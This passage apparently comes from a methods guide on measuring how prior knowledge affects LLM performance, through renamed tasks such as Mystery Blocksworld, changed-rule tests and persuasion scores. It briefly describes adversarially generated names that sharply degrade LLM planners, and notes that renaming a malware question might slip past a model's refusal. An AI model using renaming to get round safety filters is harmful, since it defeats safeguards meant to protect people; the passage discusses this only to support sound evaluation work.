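The renamed version is a sound measure of how much prior knowledge helps a model only if nothing but the names changes, and most of the effort in creating it goes into keeping everything else the same.

### Making the renamed version

The evaluator starts by listing everything in the prompt that could cue the model's prior knowledge. In the defence game, the names of the five actions could cue security knowledge, but so could "infection", host names such as "mail server", port numbers, tool names and error messages. How many of these to replace depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If it is only the effect of the action names, "infection" should stay.

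The evaluator then gives each name one replacement and uses it everywhere, including in tool descriptions, feedback and the answer key. No two names can share a replacement, because that would merge two different actions.

The new names also have to preserve the information about types and relations in the old ones. Gu and colleagues did this for Wikidata, a public database of facts that link things, such as a person and a birthplace. In their invented world, a city's new name still sounds like a city, and names that contain other names change with them. Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They shifted all dates by 39 years, which hides the real dates but keeps parents born before their children. In a network, the shared word in the host names enterprise0 and enterprise1 shows that the hosts belong together. If their new names have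 nothing in common, the renamed version lacks that information.

Some details identify a thing even after it has been renamed. A mountain 8,848 metres high is still recognisable as Everest, so Gu and colleagues left out such measurements. They also removed pages where an ordinary word could reveal a name, as "einsteinium" reveals Einstein. The catalogue number of a published software vulnerability would also identify it.

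Next, the evaluator should confirm that the correct answers haven't changed. If $f$ is the renaming, $x$ a task and $A(x)$ the set of its correct answers, then

$$A(f(x)) = f(A(x))$$

The solutions to the renamed task should be the original solutions with the names changed. A solver (a program that finds answers by searching through the rules) can check this for every item. It should return every correct answer, because a solver that returns only one and breaks ties alphabetically may pick a different answer once the names change.

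Finally, the evaluator should repeat all this with several random sets of names. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail at planning tasks. They replaced only the names, so a conventional solver could still solve every task. The worst names reduced the attacked models' success by over 70%. These names were selected to cause failures, so the result doesn't measure how much random renaming lowers performance, but it shows that the choice of names can matter more than the effect an evaluator is trying to measure.

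Suppose a model scores 78% with familiar names and 70, 72, 68, 71 and 49% under five renamings. The average knowledge advantage is 12 points, but it would be just under 8 without the last set of names and 29 with only that set. The evaluator should look at what went wrong in the last set (perhaps one of the "nonsense" names is a real word in another language) and report all five scores whether or not they find a cause.

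### Which kind of name to use

There are four common kinds of replacement, and none is neutral.

| Kind of name | Possible replacement for *isolate* | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible invented name | brell | It may resemble a real word |
| Bare label | control_1 | The number suggests an order or a priority |
| Random string | x7qk2v | It is long, and the model may copy it wrongly |
| Unrelated real word | feast | It brings in a meaning of its own |

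Invented names are usually the best choice when the text should read naturally, and a model can recognize one as the name of a person or a place without any other information. Bare labels such as control_1 and control_2 are easier to create and check, and they show explicitly that both are the same kind of thing. But a model may treat control_1 as the most important or most basic control, so the evaluator should randomly reassign the numbers for each item.

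Renaming with unrelated real words is a different kind of test, because the model has to ignore a misleading meaning as well as do without a helpful one. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes such deceptive disguises from randomised ones. Deceptive words can also set off safety filters. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a response in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped on safety grounds, rating the probability of dangerous content as medium. The task was a harmless block-stacking puzzle disguised with words like "attack" and "pain". The opposite may well happen in security tests, where a model could refuse a question about malware but answer the renamed version. That would make the advantage from prior knowledge look too small, so refusals need to be counted separately in both versions.

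### Where stored facts help, and where they don't

Gu and colleagues' parallel worlds are a good example of how much a knowledge advantage can depend on the setting. They first had a model write the documents with invented names, so that it couldn't add facts from memory, and then substituted the real names. The paper's table of statistics lists 6,290 documents in each world (its text says 6,920). Two researchers checked 798 facts on 28 of the pages and found none that contradicted its document.

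The 1,200 question pairs need several facts from different pages, for example "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" The scores are F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

| What the model could consult | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed book) | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
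| Documents from a single search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Documents from searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All the right documents, plus some irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The closed-book score with invented names was almost zero, which shows that the new names revealed very little about the original ones. The 21.4 points therefore measure how much memory contributes when the model has no text to read.

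Adding search widened the gap by 4.0 points, even though both versions of the model could then look up the facts. Search worked less well in the invented world, where the top five results contained 45.0% of the needed documents, compared with 56.1% in the real one. GPT-5-mini had also built the search index, so some of the disadvantage arose before the model began to answer. The knowledge advantage of an agent with tools therefore reflects the whole system, and a poor score on renamed tasks may be due to the search tool.

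Searching again after each step of reasoning reduced the gap to 16.2 points, 5.2 below the closed-book figure, with 52.2% of the needed documents found against 58.9%. When all the right documents were supplied, the gap reversed for all four models in the question-answering results, by between 2.0 and 10.3 points. Gu and colleagues think real names can distract a model that has been given everything it needs, because stored knowledge interferes with the supplied text. The results suggest that stored facts helped GPT-5-mini find the right documents much more than they helped it reason about them.

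The gap between scores with real names and invented names can shrink even when both scores get worse. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the gap fell from 20.8 points with one search to 12.3 with repeated searches. The score with real names dropped by 10.3 points and the score with invented names by 1.8, because the model struggled with the format that repeated searching required.

In the second task, an agent started on one page and had to reach a target page by clicking links, within 30 steps. On 1,000 pairs of pages, when GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. Letting it read the pages as well raised its success rate by 10.8 points with invented names and 1.5 points with real ones, which left a gap of 21.7 points. The other five models also still had gaps of at least 9.1 points.

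So the same text closed the gap in question answering but not in navigation, where much of it remained, probably because the agent has to guess about pages it hasn't opened yet. An agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area can head for Ghent because it knows that Ghent is in Belgium. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, its reasoning mentioned something it hadn't yet encountered on any page in 48% of steps. Adding the page text reduced this to 35%.

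### Blocksworld in disguise

The best-known renamed test uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form a required arrangement. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark for planning, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, where picking up a block becomes "attack". The model can attack an object only if "province" (nothing is on top of it) and "planet" (it is on the table) are true of that object, and "harmony" (the hand is empty) is also true. Afterwards, "pain" (the hand is holding it) is true of the object.

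GPT-4 solved 4.3% of 600 problems in this form and 2% when the names were random. PlanBench attributes GPT-4's performance on the undisguised puzzles more to pattern matching than to reasoning, because reasoning should still work when the names change.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% when the familiar terms were replaced with other English words, and 37.3% when they were replaced with newly drawn random strings. The 15.5-point drop between the two renamed versions could mean that the published renaming was in the training data, which the new strings were meant to test. But random strings may also be harder to handle than English words, and the prompt format changed too, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

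The newest results come from much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, then replaced every action, object and property name with a random string. The largest block puzzles in this set have 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

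| | All 360 tasks, familiar names | All 360, random strings | 45 Blocksworld tasks, familiar names | 45 Blocksworld, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |

Over all the tasks, the knowledge advantage is 3.9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.7 for GPT-5 and 17.8 for DeepSeek-R1. Familiar names still help all of them, but the idea that models plan only by association with familiar words doesn't fit a model that solves 231 tasks without any. (Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on disguised Blocksworld. With 45 tasks, I would not read much into a difference of four either way, and neither should an evaluator.)

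*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested how performance changes as more names are replaced. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, attempted the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, with a growing share of the action and property names replaced by meaningless tokens. It solved 67.5% with no names replaced, then 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5%, and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The small initial drop makes sense because a model can often work out one strange name from the familiar ones around it. However, with 40 problems, the changes between steps are too noisy to interpret, and even the 95% intervals for the two endpoints overlap slightly (52.0 to 79.9% and 26.3 to 55.4%).

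### Are strange names simply harder to process?

The main objection to renaming is that scores may drop for reasons other than the model losing the use of its prior knowledge. Random strings take up more tokens than ordinary words and are easy to confuse with each other or copy wrongly. Even a person who knew nothing about security might do worse with *x7qk2v* than with *isolate*.

In the experiment by Debnath and colleagues, Qwen never refused to answer, and its extra failures were all malformed actions or actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. A malformed action suggests that the model had trouble with the strings themselves, while a forbidden one suggests that it lost track of the rules. Evaluators should report the two separately, because a performance gap made up mostly of malformed actions is weak evidence that prior knowledge helped the model.

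Matching the length of the invented names to that of the familiar ones removes one difference between them. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and a common word is often a single token, while a random string takes several. The evaluator can generate a long list of invented names and keep those with the same number of tokens as the words they replace, counted separately for each model. If too few match, the evaluator can lengthen the familiar names instead. Names of equal length still differ in familiarity, because "isolate" appears often in training data and "brell" hardly ever does.

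A model may also fail a disguised task because it reaches its output limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks of Corrêa and colleagues and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Such a failure is weak evidence about the model's knowledge, so the evaluator should count these cases and, where possible, repeat them with a higher limit.

A *glossary control* tackles the objection more directly. The prompt keeps the nonsense names and the rules, and adds a list saying that *brell* means isolate, *tosk* means patch, and so on. The model now has to cope with the strange names but can use what it knows about the real actions. With $S_{G1}$ as the score in this condition, the knowledge advantage splits in two:

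$$K_1 = (S_{F1} - S_{G1}) + (S_{G1} - S_{N1})$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with familiar names, 74% with nonsense names and a glossary, and 62% with nonsense names alone. Of the 18-point drop from familiar names to nonsense names alone, 6 points come from working with strange names and 12 from not knowing what the names stand for. The 6 points may be an overestimate, because looking names up in the glossary is extra work that the model doesn't have to do with nonsense names alone.

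The split depends on the model using the glossary, which the evaluator can check by withholding the rules. The model should then score about as well on nonsense names with a glossary as on familiar names, since it has the same information in both cases. If it scores near chance on the nonsense names instead, the glossary didn't restore the knowledge, and the 12-point estimate is probably too low.

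Evaluators can also ask the model to translate the whole task back into familiar names before solving it. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* includes a prompt for turning Mystery Blocksworld back into Blocksworld. Marking the translation and the solution separately shows whether the model failed to decode the names or failed to solve the puzzle.

The solver Scorpion Maidu scores the same on the original and disguised tasks, which confirms that they are logically equivalent. But strange names don't affect a solver, so its score can't show how hard they are to read. That requires testing people. The ideal participants don't know the familiar names either, because any drop in their scores must then come from reading. Language puzzles come close to this ideal. LINGOLY-TOO, a 2025 successor to the LINGOLY olympiad benchmark, respells the language in each puzzle by rules that preserve its grammatical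 patterns. Both spellings are new to someone who has never seen the language, so if such people were randomly assigned to one spelling or the other, the difference between the groups' scores would measure the difficulty that the respelling adds. This is harder to do with security tasks because everybody has some idea of what "isolate" means.

The parallel worlds results are also evidence against the objection, at least for plausible names in ordinary prose. When models had all the right documents, they did slightly better with the invented names than with the real ones. If the invented names were much harder to process, models should have done worse with them, unless the real names distracted the models enough to hide this. Random strings in a formal planning language could still be much harder to process.

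### When the model recognises the task anyway

Renaming can also fail in the opposite direction, because a small knowledge advantage means very little if the model has recognised the task.

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine models play tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, in its ordinary form and in four disguised versions. The mildest replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name of the game. In another, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the nine numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. The last turns the sums into a story about crossing a river of width 15 in exactly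 three jumps.

Each cell below gives the percentage of moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every move was equally good, followed by the percentage of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Ordinary game | B and W | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 / 83.0 | 88.8 / 93.1 | 78.5 / 42.4 | 84.4 / 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 99.1 / 92.2 | 99.1 / 25.6 | 70.3 / 18.9 |
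| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 / 49.4 | 100 / 58.0 | 99.5 / 43.5 | 99.1 / 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 / 97.6 | 100 / 99.3 | 100 / 82.7 | 100 / 97.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the game in nearly every version, so its perfect scores could reflect either reasoning or recall. Flash Lite's results are more informative because it played almost perfectly when the numbers had to add up to 30, even though it named the game in only a quarter of its summaries for that version. Rada and Lisý conclude that competent play doesn't require recognising the game, and that models' mistakes come mostly from faulty reasoning during play.

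The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model can recognise a game without mentioning it. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe in 49.4% of summaries when only the markers had changed, but it is hard to believe that it failed to recognise a three-by-three grid with three in a row to win in the rest. Rada and Lisý themselves describe these percentages as lower bounds on recognition.

Only the B and W version is strictly a renaming. The others replace the grid with arithmetic, so a model could do better or worse depending on its skill at arithmetic. They can also take much more effort. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 3,588 tokens per move in the river story, compared with 807 in the ordinary game and 886 in the B and W version. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of names should change only the names and keep the form of the rules.

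Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning in a similar way. Despite the random strings, the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and two other domains from their structure, but it never identified the remaining four. Compared with the familiar names, the random strings reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its score had depended mainly on recognising the domains, it should have fallen more in the unrecognised ones. The equal drops are reasonable evidence against that explanation, although the domains differ in other ways and the model may have recognised more than it wrote down.

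A recognition check that relies on reasoning traces will therefore miss some cases. Asking the model directly catches more of them. Gu and colleagues told a model that each page described a real thing under a false name, asked it to guess the real thing, and discarded every page it got right. This check is deliberately stricter than the test itself, where nobody tells the model that the names are false. It cost $188 of the $372 they spent on building the two worlds.

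For the defence game, the evaluator can ask the model to match the five nonsense names to the five real actions. Random matching gets one right on average and all five right once in 120 attempts. The question belongs in a separate conversation after the scored runs, because asking it beforehand would encourage the model to look for the disguise. A correct match shows that the model can identify the actions when asked, not that it did so during the task. Traces tend to understate recognition and direct questions to overstate it, so it makes sense to use both.

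If the model rarely recognises the task by either measure, the knowledge advantage is fairly safe to interpret. If it often does, the evaluator can compare scores on recognised and unrecognised items, though the recognised ones may be easier. Rewriting the rules in more abstract language also makes the task harder to recognise. "The infection cannot leave this host" practically defines isolation, whereas "the mark cannot leave this point" is less revealing. But that change removes general ideas about infection along with the name of the action, so the evaluator has to make the same change in the familiar version if the names are to remain the only difference. No rewording will hide a structure as distinctive as Sokoban's, which a model can identify from the moves alone.

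## Changing the rules so that recall gives the wrong answer

In a changed-rule version of a task, recognising the original doesn't help the model. If it answers from memory, it gets the item wrong, and the evaluator knows in advance which wrong answer it will give.

### Agreeing, neutral and conflicting versions

The design works only on items where the stated rule and ordinary knowledge lead to different answers. Changing a rule doesn't guarantee this. For example, 15 + 26 is 42 in base 9 but 41 in base 10, whereas 12 + 13 is 25 in both, so a right answer to the second sum doesn't show which base the model used.

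Including items like 12 + 13, where the usual rule still gives the right answer, can make the effect look much smaller. Wu and colleagues asked models to write programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's success rate fell from 87.4% to 68.2% across all 164 problems. On the 53 problems where an ordinary Python program would have failed under the new rule, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%, more than twice as far.

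The evaluator also has to run the model without the rules to see which action it tends to choose. In the changed-rule version of the defence game, the correct action is to restore an infected host, so a model that would do this anyway gets full marks without using the rules. If the model's default is *restore*, the evaluator should make a different action correct or drop the item.

Each remaining item then has three versions.

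| Version | Names | Rules | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | familiar | standard | correct |
| Neutral | nonsense | changed | not suggested by the names |
| Conflicting | familiar | changed | wrong |

The neutral version is the conflicting version with nonsense names. *Brell* now spreads the infection and *durn* stops it, so the two versions require the same reasoning. With a prime marking scores under the changed rules, the cost of the conflict is

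$$C = S'_{N1} - S'_{F1}$$

If a model scores 75% on the neutral version and 61% on the conflicting one, the familiar names lowered its score by 14 points. Subtracting the conflicting score from the agreeing score would mix this effect with any difference in difficulty between the two sets of rules.

Each version of the rules needs a new conversation. A model that has just answered *isolate* under the standard rules may repeat itself, and the evaluator would record the repetition as a default error. *DERELAB* (2026) tests models on rules that have exceptions. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43.3% of the conversations in which later information changed the correct answer, compared with 5.1% on another type.

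### What the wrong answers show

Suppose a model attempts 400 conflicting items from the defence game (all figures are made up). The networks, the correct action and the default answer vary from item to item. The model gets 244 right, or 61%, and 156 wrong. It chose the default answer in 109 of the items it got wrong.

Each item has four wrong actions, so if the errors were spread evenly, 39 would fall on the default answer. Random variation would rarely change that number by more than about 11. The model's errors are therefore strongly skewed towards ordinary practice.

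A second model might also score 61% but make only 41 default errors. Its mistakes are spread almost evenly, so it probably loses track of the network or confuses the actions, and emphasising the changed rule would help it little. The same emphasis might help the first model a lot. Only the wrong answers show that the two models need different remedies.

The figure of 39 is a high estimate of the errors due to chance, because it spreads out all 156 errors, including those that prior knowledge caused. The 47 errors that don't fall on the default answer are split among three actions, or about 16 each. If ordinary confusion also puts about 16 errors on the default answer, prior knowledge explains the other 93, or 23% of all 400 answers. This estimate assumes that the model has no other reason to favor the default answer, such as its being first in the list. The neutral version tests this assumption,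 because if the model wrongly picks the matching nonsense name just as often, knowledge of security can't be the reason.

Default errors are much rarer when the names are invented. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with fictitious ones. All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result, but only 1.0 to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched the original, real-world answer. Familiar content had helped the models, though apparently not by supplying remembered answers. An evaluator shouldn't expect such low rates in a changed-rule test, where familiar names can still prompt the usual answer. The questions were also open-ended, so 3% isn't comparable with the 25% expected by chance from four wrong options.

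### Eleven tasks with altered conditions

The founding study of this design is the one by Wu and colleagues. They describe a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under a set of conditions $w$ that they call a world model. In arithmetic, $f$ is addition and $w$ includes the number base. The default world $w^{\text{default}}$ contains the conditions behind most examples of the task in ordinary text, and a counterfactual world $w^{\text{cf}}$ changes at least one of them. The model's answer is

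$$h(f,w,x)=\arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f,x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big)$$

The model's answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability, given descriptions of the task and the conditions. If the task is equally hard under the usual and counterfactual conditions, a model with a general procedure for addition should do about equally well under both. A lower score under the counterfactual conditions suggests that part of its skill depends on the usual ones.

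These are GPT-4's percentage scores on seven of the eleven tasks when it was instructed to think step by step. The last column gives its scores on a comprehension check under the changed condition.

| Task | Changed condition | Usual | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | lists numbered from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
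| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | numbers must be mixed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Placing objects on a map | compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Logical deduction | premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Recalling a note of a melody | a different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

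The other four tasks were writing programs, finding the subject and verb in English sentences with a different word order, drawing rotated objects with code, and fingering chords on retuned guitars and ukuleles. Half of the chess openings were legal, so GPT-4's 53.6% is close to chance.

To check that a model understood the changed rules, Wu and colleagues asked a much easier question whose answer would be different under the original rules. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10, so the answer shows which base the model is using. Asking for the number after 12 wouldn't show this, because it is 13 in both bases. GPT-4 passed 90% of the base-9 checks, so failing to notice the base can't explain most of its wrong sums.

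On the programming task, GPT-3.5 passed 94.1% of the checks for understanding the numbering rule under the usual numbering, but only 25.9% under the changed one. Its score of 10.6% on the changed task is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning, because it often hadn't understood the rule. The check required running a small program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they found no way to test understanding of the rule without also testing some programming.

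Accuracy also depended on how common the changed condition is. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which are common in computing, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, although these are closer to base 10. PaLM-2, an early Google model, placed more objects correctly when north and south were swapped (95%) than on a normal map (84%), possibly because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis. A security evaluator should therefore try several changed rules, since these also vary in how common they are. For example, some companies may well use "isolate" to mean a partial disconnection, but hardly any text describes isolation that spreads an infection.

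### Reasoning models and swapped operators

Wu and colleagues tested models from early 2023, before there were reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The gap between performance under the usual rules and under changed rules has since shrunk for the strongest models on short problems, but it is still large on harder problems.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models programs in a small version of C and asked for the final values of the variables. The prompt included formal rules for every operation. In the swapped version, + meant subtraction, < meant "greater than", and so on. In the unfamiliar version, the operations kept their usual meanings but were written with symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations,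 and the scores below are percentages for one of them.

| Model | Programs | No rules | Standard | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | short | 68 | 78 | 38 | 2 |
| o3-mini | short | 94 | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | short | 100 | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | short | 93 | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | long | 57 | 51 | 23 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | long | 73 | 69 | 49 | 26 |

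On the short programs, which had a median of 19 lines, swapping the operators lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3 points and GPT-5-mini's by 20. On computer-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini lost 43 points and GPT-5-mini lost 37, but not all of that came from the conflict with prior knowledge. Unfamiliar symbols alone lowered Gemini's score by 20 points and GPT-5-mini's by 28.

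Even this split is approximate, because the unfamiliar symbols made the programs longer. The median length of the short programs grew from 81 to 142 tokens, while swapping left it unchanged. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) avoids this problem by using new symbols that are each a single token.

Thimmaiah and colleagues first tested whether the models could match formal rules to plain descriptions and the reverse. Nearly all the models scored close to 100%. But models that could match the rules did not always apply them throughout a program. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, scored 71% on the swapped short programs with one notation and 7% with the other. A changed-rule score can therefore depend heavily on how the evaluator writes the rule. Someone repeating the test could also measure the rate of default errors by running every program under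 the ordinary meanings and counting how many of the model's wrong answers match the results.

Extended reasoning doesn't always help. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered famous puzzles and competition problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the original puzzle. On 80 puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 67.7% without extended reasoning and 37.2% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 52.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

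Cutting Qwen's reasoning short raised its score on 34 altered competition problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Jang and colleagues' prompts resemble well-known problems with one odd condition, whereas the C programs come with pages of rules and have no well-known answer. More reasoning may help a model carry out an unfamiliar calculation, but may also give it more chances to revert to a familiar one.

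They also report a score that counts only the attempts in which the model appeared to understand the altered condition. On the puzzles, this score reversed one comparison. QwQ beat Qwen2.5-32B by 38.4% to 30.2% over all attempts, but trailed it by 39.1% to 40.9% over the attempts that passed the comprehension check, a difference well within the margin of error. 97.7% of QwQ's attempts passed, against 73.0% of Qwen2.5-32B's. An evaluator should report both scores, because filtering by comprehension leaves a different set of attempts for each model.

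The models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-6 Astra's results in *ICLWorld* suggest that changed rules can still be difficult for newer models.

### Measuring the pull between prompt and memory

*ClashEval* (2024) varies the size of the conflict, which a count of default errors does not capture. It gives models a document in which the answer to a question is slightly or heavily distorted. It then sorts their responses into those that follow the model's prior (what it would say without the document), those that follow the document, and those that follow neither.

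| Model | Only the document is correct: follows document | Only the prior is correct: follows document | Only the prior is correct: follows prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o, both models from 2024, accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. A test containing only correct documents would not have shown this difference.

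The evaluator can vary the edited restore time in the longer defence game in the same way, changing it from three turns to four, ten or a hundred, and plot how often the model's choices fit the stated number. A sudden fall at a hundred would suggest that the model doesn't use implausible values, while a low rate at every value would suggest that it isn't using the stated number.

A model's preference can also shift without changing its final answer. To measure such shifts, Du and colleagues define a persuasion score in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). For a context $c$, a question $q$ and possible answers $a$,

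$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

Here $p(a\mid q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ averaged over all the contexts in the test. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it rises as they move further from the average. Its unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion over contexts:

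$$\chi(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

It measures how much the answer to a question depends on what the prompt says.

Suppose a model chooses only between *isolate* and *restore*, and sees the standard and changed rules equally often. Its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 under the standard rules, and 0.3 and 0.7 under the changed ones, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The persuasion score of the changed rules is

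$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}\approx 0.18$$

The standard rules score about 0.23, so the susceptibility is about 0.21 nats. It would be 0.69 nats for a model that always followed the rules and zero for one that ignored them.

The persuasion score measures how far the answers move, but not whether they move in the right direction. It could be high even if the changed rules confused the model so much that it always chose *monitor*. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context shifts the model's answers towards a chosen target. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. In the defence game, the target would be the correct answer under the changed rules. Both scores require answer probabilities. If the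 model's provider doesn't supply them, an evaluator can estimate them by running the same prompt many times.

Some stored knowledge is harder to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contexts were less persuasive for facts that change over time or are disputed, and that these traits predicted persuasion better than a fact's popularity did. This is a problem for systems that look up recent documents, because changeable facts are the ones they most need to update. Security practice also changes, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a rule in the prompt will override a debatable practice more easily than a settled one.

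The evidence in the prompt also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two experiments. In one, by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time after the researchers replaced a name in the passage. In the other, by Xie and colleagues, models followed fluent contrary evidence 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A coherent explanation is much stronger evidence than a single changed word in a passage that otherwise supports the old answer.

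Models may do worst when only part of the world is changed. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names and numbers in their documents, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious and then partly recovered. In the mixed documents, the remaining familiar names could still lead the model to recall facts that contradicted the text. The defence game is also mixed, since only two of its five rules change. Its results may therefore not apply to a system in which every action is new.

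According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), earlier work found components inside models that seemed to promote either the stored answer or the one in the prompt, but later experiments found that these components can switch roles when the conflict between the two answers changes slightly. Evaluators therefore can't yet rely on any single component to show which source a model used.

### Keeping the changed task equally hard

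A lower score under changed rules may only mean that the new task is harder. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may recall the melody in its usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

The neutral version controls for most of this, because its rules are as hard as those of the conflicting version. The evaluator can also make the rule change more symmetrical. In the original defence game, isolating a host under the changed rules spreads the infection at once, which no action does under the standard rules. A better change would swap the full descriptions of *isolate* and *restore*, so that *restore* would confine the infection to the host and *isolate* would start a three-turn reinstall. The prompt would contain the same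 sentences, and a solver would need the same number of steps to find the answer.

Worked examples can show whether a model did poorly only because it lacked practice with the new procedure. With 16 examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, closing most of the gap with its base 10 score of 99.9%. But the higher score measures learning from examples as well as following a stated rule, so the evaluator should report it separately.

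The gap also depends on how difficult the items are. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 83.4% on four-digit sums in base 10 but 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues suggest that added complexity lowers accuracy less when a model has memorised the answers than when it has to work them out. In the defence game, a larger network could widen the gap for the same reason, so the evaluator should compare versions at each network size.

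The test can also overestimate a model's ability to reason under new rules. Rotated drawings, for example, may be in the training data. A model may also translate the changed task back into the usual one. Some of the logic problems swapped one word for another, such as "dogs" for "headphones", and a model could undo the swap and recall a familiar argument. Exchanging *isolate* and *restore* allows the same shortcut. A model that takes this shortcut has used the rules but hasn't shown that it can reason about an action with new effects. Lists numbered from 1 are harder to translate back, because subtracting one from every index breaks other parts of the program.

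### Rules that look like mistakes

A security professional who read that isolating a host spreads the infection might reasonably suspect a typo. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models treated unexpected statements in the prompt as errors so often that they named the behavior *input distrust*. In one case, the prompt stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but the model treated the "not" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

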